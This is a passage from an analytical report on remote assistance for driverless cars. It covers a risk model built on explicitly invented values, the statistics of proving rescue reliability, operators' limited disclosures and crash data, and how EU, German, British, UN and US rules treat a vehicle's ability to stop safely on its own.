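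Training makes these rescues faster, as Austin showed, but responders still have to do them. If anything, it makes a police officer the obvious person to call on. In 2024 a Waymo failed to complete a U-turn in San Francisco and held up Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade. Police officers who were already nearby drove it away, according to Police1. No company crew could have got there as quickly.

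A company could relieve responders of the less urgent cases by employing more field staff. Suppose each retrieval takes a crew 40 minutes, including travel. If the 63 or so retrievals during the blackout had been spread evenly over 11 hours, four crews could have handled them. If they had all come within three hours, Waymo would have needed 14 crews, and more if traffic jams had slowed them down. Unlike a remote agent, a crew in Phoenix can't help a vehicle in San Francisco. Each city therefore needs enough crews for its own worst day, and most of those crews would have little to do on a normal day.

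Supervisors at the hearing discussed a cheaper option, in which Waymo would use workers from companies such as DoorDash, the delivery service, to help stalled cars. These workers could close doors and perhaps stand by a car until a technician came. Letting them drive would be harder, because Waymo would have to trust many more people with manual mode.

Cities have limited power to insist on any of this. Barmann reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie took the problem to the state after the July gridlock because California regulates robotaxis and San Francisco can't. Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

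## Whether the fallback can be counted on to limit risk

Remote agents and roadside crews get most stuck vehicles moving again, but whether a company can rely on them for safety depends on how often they fail and what happens to the vehicle when they do.

### Taking credit for a backup

Developers often write a *safety case* for a vehicle, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. Waymo (2025) describes a safety case as a formal way to explain how a company decides that its vehicles can go on public roads without a human driver.

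A safety case *takes credit* for a backup when its argument would fail without that backup. For example, an ADS might mishandle one hard situation in 1,000, which its maker considers too many. If remote agents catch 99% of those failures, only one hard situation in 100,000 ends badly. If the maker finds that rate acceptable, it is accepting a weaker ADS than it would without the agents.

To earn that credit, the company has to show that the agents will be available when the vehicle requests help, that their answer will be correct and arrive in time to affect the outcome, and that whatever made the ADS fail will not also make the agents fail. The last condition is needed because the calculation multiplies the failure rates of the ADS and the agents, which works only if the failures are independent.

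Whether the agents fail independently of the ADS is easy to overlook, but it greatly affects the risk. If the agents cannot handle one in ten of the ADS's failures either, because both have the same weakness, the two fail together about once in 9,000 hard situations, instead of once in 100,000 if their failures were independent. Better agents would hardly help, because even if they handled every other case perfectly, both would still fail once in 10,000 hard situations.

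Remote agents depend largely on the vehicle they help. Kröger and Brettin point out that once a vehicle has stopped, its ADS and sensors are still the agent's main source of data. A failing camera that gives the ADS bad data may therefore mislead the agent too, and if the connection drops, the problem goes back to the ADS that could not handle it. A roadside technician sees the scene directly but arrives too late to affect the first few minutes.

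The companies seem to differ in how much they rely on remote help. Motional told Senator Markey that its remote help is not a failsafe, which amounts to not counting on it to limit risk. McNamara called Waymo's practice of asking for remote help even when the car could proceed "a helpful safety redundancy", and Steakley described Tesla's remote driving as a "redundancy measure", but neither said how much risk the redundancy removes.

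### A simple model of the risk

The expected harm per million miles, *R*, can be written as

$$R = n\,[(1-q)\,h_0 + q(1-p)\,h_1 + q\,p\,h_2]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Hard situations per million miles | 100 |
| *q* | Share of them in which the vehicle asks for help | 0.99 |
| *p* | Share of requests that get a correct answer in time | 0.99 |
| *h*<sub>0</sub> | Chance of harm if the vehicle carries on unaware | 0.01 |
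| *h*<sub>1</sub> | Chance of harm if it waits without help | 0.001 |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> | Chance of harm if it moves with help | 0.0001 |

All the values are invented, because no company has published real ones. With these values, missed requests contribute 0.010 to *R*, unaided waits 0.001 and helped moves 0.010. The total is about 0.021, or one harmful event every 48 million miles. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two values at a time.

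| What changes | *R* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| Help is always correct and in time (*p* = 1) | 0.020 |
| The vehicle fails to ask a tenth as often (*q* = 0.999) | 0.012 |
| Help never arrives (*p* = 0) | 0.109 |
| An outage cuts good answers to 30% (*p* = 0.3) | 0.082 |
| The same outage, but waiting is ten times safer (*h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.0001) | 0.020 |

Perfecting the agents barely lowers *R*, because they already answered 99% of requests well and can do nothing about requests the vehicle never sends. Cutting those missed requests to a tenth of their original number nearly halves *R*.

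Even so, *R* would be about five times as high without help in this example. That benefit depends on the assumption that waiting is ten times as dangerous as moving with help. If the two were equally safe, *p* would cancel out of the formula and an unanswered request would only cause a delay, as Aurora requires of its lorries.

The outage resembles the San Francisco blackout, when responses slowed because so many cars requested help at once. *R* roughly quadruples even though the vehicles are no worse than before. Making the stopped vehicle ten times safer returns *R* to its everyday level without adding agents.

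If the vehicle waits whenever it has no good answer, and waiting is no safer than moving with help, then *R* can't exceed *n*[(1−*q*)*h*<sub>0</sub> + *qh*<sub>1</sub>], however badly the agents do. A company could promise this limit on any day. The limit depends on how reliably the vehicle recognises trouble and how safely it waits, and both depend on the vehicle and on where the company lets it drive.

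The condition fails when a vehicle gets a wrong answer. The model assumes that a vehicle stays put unless it gets a correct answer, but the Waymo in Austin acted on a wrong one and passed the school bus. If the 1% of requests that go badly all ended that way, and each was as dangerous as carrying on unaware, *R* would be 0.030, and a wrong answer would do ten times as much harm as no answer.

Waiting can also become more dangerous just when help is scarce. Tandon and colleagues describe severe weather in Austin during which several driverless cars stopped where they partly blocked traffic and limited how far ahead human drivers could see. If an outage doubled *h*<sub>1</sub> and cut *p* to 0.3, *R* would reach 0.15, about seven times its everyday level.

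*h*<sub>1</sub> must also include the manoeuvre that gets the vehicle to its stopping place. McNamara wrote that Waymo designs its ADS to pull over after it detects a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. The Waymo in Santa Monica stayed where it was at first, so this rule seems to have exceptions. Not depending on an agent helps if the link is down, but it makes the vehicle safer only if what the vehicle does alone is safe. Cruise's taxi also pulled over without waiting for anyone, while a woman was underneath it.

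A real safety case would not reduce to one formula. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a new software release is ready, and says it is currently impossible to combine every source of risk into a single number. The model can suggest which quantities matter most, but it can't show how safe any fleet is.

### How many rescues it would take to prove it

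Say a company wants to show that remote help fails in fewer than one rescue in 100,000. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* rescues is (1−*f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$f_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To get the bound down to one in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 rescues with no failures, about 470,000 with one failure, or about 630,000 with two.

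A large operator could collect 300,000 everyday rescues fairly quickly. Waymo drives four million miles a week, so if it answered one request every 100 miles, which is a guess, it would reach that number in less than eight weeks.

Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, because most wrong answers cause no crash. Steakley wrote that Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo's team leads review samples. A company that checked one session in 100 would need 30 million sessions to check 300,000.

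Replays would be quicker. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it could mix recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work. At 30 seconds each, 300,000 replays would take 2,500 hours of agents' time, or about a day and a half with 70 agents on duty around the clock. The replays would have to be indistinguishable from live requests, and Waymo would have to keep enough agents free to handle the live ones.

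Rare conditions are much harder to cover. A representative set of rescues must include some made during blackouts, storms and network failures. Requests during the same blackout are not independent evidence, because they share a cause and queue for the same agents, so the 1,593 stops in San Francisco were closer to one test than to 1,593 independent ones.

Counting whole events would be more honest, but there are very few of them. If remote help came through ten citywide emergencies without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such emergencies would still be 26%. (The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

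The evidence also goes out of date, because a new software release can change when vehicles ask for help and what they do while they wait. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's reviews combine tests of the new release with relevant data from earlier releases, and the company's confidence in its predictions can depend on which data it uses. Even with the same software, results from a small fleet may not hold for a much larger one.

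It should be easier to show that the vehicle waits safely. In the model, a one in 10,000 chance of harm per stop was low enough to cancel the effect of the outage, and 30,000 stops without harm would support that figure. A company can also stage stops on a closed road instead of waiting for a blackout, though this won't reproduce an inattentive driver approaching from behind.

### What the companies have disclosed

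All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their agents step in. Their reasons varied:

- **Waymo:** McNamara called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors the company's engineering progress. He also argued that the raw number of requests says little about the ADS, which settles most of them before an agent answers.
- **May Mobility:** Nicole DuPuis, who leads its policy work, wrote that the rate keeps changing and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.
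- **Nuro:** James Owens, its chief legal officer, warned that details could create security vulnerabilities.
- **Aurora:** Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies.

Markey's office accused the companies of hiding how autonomous their vehicles are. The companies have a point about the raw request rate, which is a poor measure of safety. The rate could fall because the vehicles meet fewer situations they can't handle, which lowers *n* in the model and makes the fleet safer, or because they fail to notice more of those situations, which lowers *q* and makes the fleet more dangerous.

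That is a reason to publish better figures alongside the request rate. The share of correct answers, the longest waits, and the number of times an ADS accepted a wrong answer all bear directly on safety. Waymo probably has some of these figures, since McNamara wrote that it scores its agents on correctness and handling time.

Cruise disclosed how often its cars received remote help only after The New York Times reported in November 2023 that its staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that remote staff were assisting the cars 2% to 4% of the time. He added that the newspaper's figure counted sessions started by the cars, many of which the cars resolved before a person looked. These figures are now out of date, and they measure how often the cars requested help rather than how well staff responded.

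Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on how often its agents answer requests from its cars. In February, the cars drove about 340 miles for every hour an agent spent on duty. If each answer took a minute, agents could have answered at most about one request every six miles. The real rate may be far lower.

Waymo has published more about what it measures than about the results. Favarò and colleagues list 12 criteria for approving a release. One of them, "impeded progress", covers improper stops, slowdowns and strandings (stops that end in retrieval). For this criterion, Waymo compares the predicted performance with targets for:

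- stops near fast roads
- delays to other vehicles
- trips that end with someone recovering the car away from a depot
- the estimated contribution of all these events to collisions.

The last of these is close to what *h*<sub>1</sub> stands for, so Waymo apparently does estimate how dangerous its stops are. But Favarò and colleagues deliberately left out the targets and reported no results.

None of the 12 criteria deals specifically with remote help. Waymo puts remote and roadside assistance in an "operational layer", which four of the criteria cover. Favarò and colleagues cite those four as examples of criteria based on process, such as whether staff have completed the planned hazard analyses. Waymo may well test its agents' performance in its separate reviews of operational and incident readiness, but it has not published those reviews.

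Other developers also struggle to decide whether their evidence justifies a release. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of ADS testing at several companies, identified this, and not just producing more evidence, as the most basic difficulty. Participants reported no generally effective solution.

### What the audit of Waymo covered

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its agents and applies its procedures, and watched the work at one site for several days. They also looked at cybersecurity and checked that the agents' work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving, according to McNamara. They concluded that Waymo followed a best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

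A second audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case. Waymo reports that TÜV SÜD reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff, and found that the process followed the consortium's guidance and the international standard ISO 15026-2.

The audits are useful evidence that the programme exists in the form Waymo describes and that its staff follow the procedures. But Waymo's account of them doesn't report what share of answers were correct or how long responses took under heavy load, so it can't be used to set a value for *p*. The audit criteria also came from the industry. Aurora, one of the companies Markey questioned, belongs to the consortium and says it led the work on defining remote assistance.

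Waymo announced the audits in November 2025. The blackout came in December, and the wrong answer about the school bus came in January 2026. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's programme for first responders, yet dispatchers struggled to get through during the blackout. These failures don't show that the auditors were wrong, because auditors can confirm that a company has a sensible procedure for a surge without finding out how many requests a minute would overwhelm it.

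### The operators' evidence

Operators can reply that their vehicles, with remote and roadside help, crash much less than human drivers. Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
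| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo announced these results on 24 September and estimated that at least 841 people had avoided injury, counting one person for each injury crash avoided.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, the basic method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the data. The comparison also includes crashes in which someone hit a Waymo that had stopped in the road. If cars waiting for help often caused serious injuries this way, a 95% reduction would hardly be possible.

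The improvement is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, such as when a driver hits a stopped car from behind. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. They made up nearly half of its injury crashes. Most of them probably happened in ordinary traffic, but the comparison doesn't separate out cars that were waiting for help.

A second argument is that layered defences are valuable. Owens wrote that Nuro uses several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails, others still prevent harm. In the model, even agents who answered only half the requests well would cut the harm by about 40% compared with having no agents. That reduction is worth keeping even though nobody has proved that help works 99.999% of the time.

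A company can use remote help without counting on it to limit risk. It would make the vehicle safe enough to wait alone and treat any safety the agents add as extra. The vehicle's own safety and the remote help have to stay separate, though. Some of the benefit is lost if the company accepts a weaker ADS because it trusts the agents, or if an agent can get a safely stopped car to move.

Some rescues also end a hazard sooner. The agent who directed the Waymo to the kerb in Santa Monica cleared a traffic lane outside a school without waiting for a technician. Tesla's remote drivers may have saved many cars from sitting in traffic for long, but the company keeps secret how often they take over, which weakens its case on this point.

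### What a fleet average can't show

Waymo's crash record results from everything the company does, including its software, its remote agents, its roadside crews and its decisions about when to suspend service. Waymo calls remote assistance "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely". If so, the agents deserve some of the credit, and researchers can't tell from the record how safe the cars would be without them. That would require data from similar driving in which help was missing or late.

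Fleets with nearly the same average risk on ordinary days can differ widely in an outage. Two imaginary fleets both have the model's values, except that waiting is ten times safer in the second. On ordinary days, *R* is 0.021 for the first fleet and 0.020 for the second, a difference that would take hundreds of billions of miles to detect by counting harmful events. In the outage, *R* rises to 0.082 for the first fleet and stays at 0.020 for the second.

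Rare events also make up very little of the mileage. Even if all 829 Waymos in the San Francisco blackout area had driven at 10 mph for all 11 hours, they would have covered about 91,000 miles, or one mile in 3,000 of Waymo's record. If serious crashes had been 100 times as likely as usual that day, the chance of seeing one would still have been only about one in ten. So the lack of any visible effect on the average is almost no evidence of how well the arrangement works in a blackout.

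The comparison leaves out some harm. It covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to answer the questions raised by the closed freeway lanes. It also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. This is fair, because police data on human drivers work the same way, but it excludes the moped rider who fell in front of a Waymo in San Francisco without touching it, and the patient whose ambulance was delayed by a stopped Waymo. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

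Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked, and doesn't claim that the comparison proves the cars are safe enough.

Setting separate limits is one way to keep a good average from hiding a bad day. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety cases, distinguishes "global" acceptance criteria from "scenario-based" ones. A company could set one limit for crashes per million miles across the fleet and another for harm during a citywide blackout, and require its vehicles to meet both.

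A company could test the second limit without waiting for a real blackout. It could send its agents recorded requests at the rate a blackout would produce, and measure how quickly the queue grew and how many answers were wrong. At the same time, it could leave requests from test cars on a closed course unanswered. Waymo's records from 20 December 2025 would be a good place to start.

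## What laws and standards require of the vehicle and of its remote support

A company can decide how far to rely on remote agents unless a law stops it. The main legal question is whether an operator may name a remote or roadside person as the safety fallback, or whether the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. European rules mostly require the vehicle to do so. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, and the states set their own conditions.

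### What the technical standards say about who makes the stop

Lawmakers often borrow definitions from engineering standards, which disagree about who brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* compares several of these definitions. In J3016, either a user or the ADS may do it. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, doesn't specify who does it. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on the safety of automated driving, makes it a capability of the ADS. A company could therefore cite J3016 to support having a remote person stop the vehicle, as long as it didn't call the vehicle Level 4.

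British guidance is firmer. BSI Flex 1886 calls for the vehicle to be able to stop using its own on-board systems after the link fails, and says that braking in a straight line may not be low-risk. A companion guide, BSI Flex 1887, covers the human factors of remote operation. In the United States, the main document is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on remote assistance, published in November 2023. TÜV SÜD used it in its audit of Waymo. All three documents are voluntary.

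### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how manufacturers get approval for fully automated vehicles. It requires the automated driving system to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in) or has a failure that prevents it from driving. A remote agent may help, but "shall not drive" the vehicle.

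The regulation lists what the agent may do. While the vehicle is stationary, the agent can confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the agent can ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h (about 4 mph). Motional's practice of approving the ADS's plan fits this list well, and Waymo's 2 mph prompt probably does too, but Tesla's remote driving does not.

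In the construction-site example, these rules require the vehicle to stop before an agent can help if the site is outside the ODD. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only once the cause of the stop is gone, and the agent's response does not remove the construction site. On a plain reading, the agent could have the vehicle moved out of the way at walking pace but could not guide it through the site at normal speed.

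The rule for driving on after a stop is weaker than the rule for stopping. Either the vehicle's self-checks or the remote agent may confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, so one mistaken person could release a vehicle that had stopped correctly. After a collision, either may also confirm that the vehicle is in a "safe operational state". The regulation doesn't expressly require a search for someone under the car.

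It also sets fairly loose requirements for the stop itself. The vehicle must come to rest in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². In the simulation by Brettin and colleagues, braking slightly more gently than this still led to rear-end collisions. A stop within the limit can therefore still be unsafe, although the manufacturer must also take the surrounding traffic into account.

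So far, these approvals have capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap in March 2026, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, but the cap still applies to robotaxis. Even 1,500 vehicles would be enough for a surge like San Francisco's, which involved 829 vehicles.

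### Germany

Germany has separate laws for vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles that people drive remotely. The Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021 and its implementing regulation on 1 July 2022, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). Under the act, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it loses the radio link. A remote supervisor can approve manoeuvres, but the vehicle must refuse any that would endanger people. This makes the companies' assurance about bad advice a legal duty, though an ADS that has misread a school bus's lights may not recognise the danger.

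In Germany, remote driving has its own ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. The person driving remotely is legally the driver, but if the link breaks or an essential system fails, the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition "selbstständig" (by itself) and without endangering other road users.

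The ordinance requires the vehicle to stop somewhere as safe as possible and switch on its hazard lights, but the company can choose between a straight stop, an in-lane stop and a shoulder stop. The company may also use driving functions less advanced than the highly automated ones defined in German traffic law. This is generous, because simple driver assistance normally depends on a person who is watching the road, and a car braking at 3.41 m/s² from the ordinance's top speed of 80 km/h needs 72 m and six and a half seconds to stop.

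The ordinance may be stricter than it looks, because not endangering anyone is a demanding requirement. Much depends on how strictly the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves each vehicle, interprets this requirement. The company must submit a safety concept based on two ISO standards. The vehicle also needs automatic emergency braking, and lane keeping if it uses the autobahn. Neither of these may simply also serve as the stopping system.

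The rule on latency is much more exact. The delay from camera to screen plus the delay from the controls to the vehicle's actuators may total 0.2 seconds. Above that, the remote driver has to slow down so that the car covers no more ground during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v \times \frac{0.2}{t}$$

where *v* is the speed when the delay exceeds the limit and *t* is the delay in seconds. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds brings the limit down to 40 km/h. If the delay persists, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed, which gives 32 km/h and then about 26. A four-second delay like those in Minneapolis would cut 50 km/h to 2.5 km/h at the first step.

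Lowering the permitted speed as delay increases is a sensible way to deal with a link that gets worse gradually. However, the rule counts delay only until the command reaches the actuators, so it leaves out the time they take to respond. On the research car in Luxembourg, the counted delays total about 0.23 seconds, which would allow 44 km/h instead of 50. The steering then took roughly another 0.27 seconds to respond, which is longer than the legal limit for all the counted delays combined. The ordinance partly makes up for this by requiring a display of the car's estimated stopping distance, including the driver's reaction time.

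A remote driver must be at least 21, have held a European licence for three years, complete training and pass a breath test before each shift. The driver must be in Germany and may control only one vehicle at a time. If the equipment detects that the driver has left the desk or ignored a warning about inattention, the vehicle must stop itself.

When a state authority decides whether an area is suitable for remote driving, it disregards shortcomings that appear only in extraordinary circumstances or through force majeure. Without this exception, very few areas might qualify. But a long blackout could well count as extraordinary, so an authority might approve an area without considering how remote driving would work there during one.

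### Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. So a company can't obtain authorisation for a self-driving vehicle and also rely on a remote person to catch its mistakes as they happen. The vehicle may still have remote support. If it carries nobody who could take over, a licensed operator has to deal with problems that arise on the journey.

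The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and many of the detailed requirements depend on secondary legislation.

In non-binding advice to the government in February 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended prohibiting remote driving from beyond the line of sight with nobody in the vehicle, unless a company had special permission. It also recommended a ban on driving British vehicles from abroad, and thought that remote drivers should not be liable for faults they could not control, such as a lost connection.

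### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two closely related texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including European countries and Japan. It is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

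The other text is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States would have to implement through their own rulemaking. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft set no quantitative performance requirements.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the UN rules, distinguishes systems that need a fallback user from those designed to work without one. If a fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle must get itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's version of a minimal risk condition.

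The rules are vaguer about remote help. The draft mentioned "remote" 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Experts drafting the guidance could not agree on what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" meant. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives both terms the same meaning: the ADS needs support with tactical functions but still performs the entire driving task.

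That wording is awkward because tactical functions, such as deciding whether to overtake, are part of the driving task. SAE's empty bag example has the same problem. A company could use this ambiguity to give agents quite a large role in safety.

### The United States

NHTSA regulates vehicle safety but has no standard for how remote assistance must work. It can still seek a recall when it finds a safety defect, as with the way Waymo's vehicles responded to school buses, but it usually does so after something has gone wrong.

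In the March letter that asked the agency to investigate, Markey (2026) acknowledged that remote agents "are not inherently unsafe" and may be "an important redundancy mechanism". Senator Markey's office (2026) also promised a bill with standards for where agents work, how much latency is acceptable, what qualifications agents need and what companies must report. None of these standards covers whether the vehicle can stop safely without an agent.

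NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance instead. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*. Possible chapters include emergency responders, safety management and remote support. The agency plans to release drafts chapter by chapter, but the complete guidance is unlikely before late 2027.

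California's vehicle code goes further and requires an automated vehicle to be "capable of coming to a complete stop" if the operator doesn't take over after a failure. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which updated its rules in 2026, also requires driverless cars to have a communication link with a remote operator. The remote operator therefore supplements the vehicle's own ability to stop. But a car could meet that part of the code even if it stopped in a bad place, such as across a fire station's exit.

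Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 California law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also requires a telephone line for emergency officials. A person must now answer their calls within 30 seconds, an improvement on the long waits during the San Francisco blackout. But this limit covers only answering the call, and the car may take much longer to move.

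California's utility commission is considering new rules in Rulemaking 25-08-013, and a separate complaint could affect whether it enforces the commitments companies have already made. At a hearing on 30 June, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026), lawyers for a union, SEIU, asked the commission to penalise Waymo for carrying unaccompanied children, partly because its passenger safety plan doesn't allow it. Waymo describes its remote and roadside help in the same kind of plan. If the commission can penalise a company for departing from its plan, Waymo could also be penalised for not providing the help it describes. The judges had not ruled on the complaint, and asked whether one of this kind had ever led to a penalty.

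EMS1 reported in June 2026 that Texas now requires licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. Senate Bill 2807, the 2025 law behind these rules, also requires a company to state that its vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system (ADS) fails. As in Europe, the vehicle itself must be able to do this, but Texas relies on the company's own statement.

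### What the rules measure

The table compares the two most detailed European rules with the federal position in the United States.

| | Germany, remote driving | EU, fully automated vehicles | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board stop required? | Yes, if the link or an essential system fails | Yes, at the edge of the ODD or after a serious failure | No |
| Latency limit | 0.2 s in total, then lower speeds | None | None |
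| Agent qualifications | Age, licence, training, fitness | None in the technical requirements | None |
| Staffing ratio | One vehicle per driver at a time | None | None |
| Time to answer a request | Not applicable, as the driver is always connected | None | None |
| Records and reports | Independent study with yearly reports | Vehicle records each request and reply | Crash reports |

Germany's rule sets the strictest requirements for remote staff because they are driving the vehicle. Applying all of it to remote assistance would make little sense. Requiring one agent per vehicle would eliminate most of the savings from driverless taxis, and a 0.2-second limit would hardly matter for advice that takes several seconds to give.

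None of the three sets a minimum share of correct answers or a maximum wait when many vehicles request help at once. The EU comes closest to making these measurable. It requires each vehicle to record, to within a second, when it sent a request and when a reply arrived, so an authority with access to the data could work out how long vehicles waited. Those times would not show whether the answers were right, and there is no entry for a request that the vehicle failed to send.

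The UN rules have a different gap. They include reports of failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE pointed out in *ADS* (April 2026) that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre, so a company could have many unsafe stops and report none as failures.

### Why regulators leave so much open

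Regulators have reasons for not setting more numerical requirements. The European Commission considers automated driving too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the UN draft similarly relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A test of a few fixed scenarios might miss a rare failure, and a manufacturer could design its software to pass that test.

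Flexible rules can also cover vehicles that work differently. A lorry that pulls off the motorway when nobody answers can wait longer for a reply than a taxi stopped in a junction. May Mobility objected to publishing its request rate because companies don't measure it in a standard way, and the same objection applies to legal limits. A cap on requests would also reward companies whose vehicles fail to notice trouble.

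Germany also responded to the uncertainty by making its ordinance temporary. *Teleoperated driving*, a comment on the 2024 draft by the law firm Bird & Bird, attributes the lack of type approval to the ministry's apparent view that the technology was still in a trial phase. The final ordinance requires each vehicle's keeper to fund or arrange independent research into its effects on traffic safety and on the remote driver, with a final report after three years. The first of those reports should arrive before the ordinance expires.

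These arguments are good reasons not to set one latency limit or staffing ratio for every fleet, but weaker reasons not to measure results. A regulator could let each company choose its own staffing and still require it to report how long its vehicles waited, how often its agents were wrong and where its vehicles stopped. Companies would first need common definitions, and the UN experts have found it hard to define even the word "remote".
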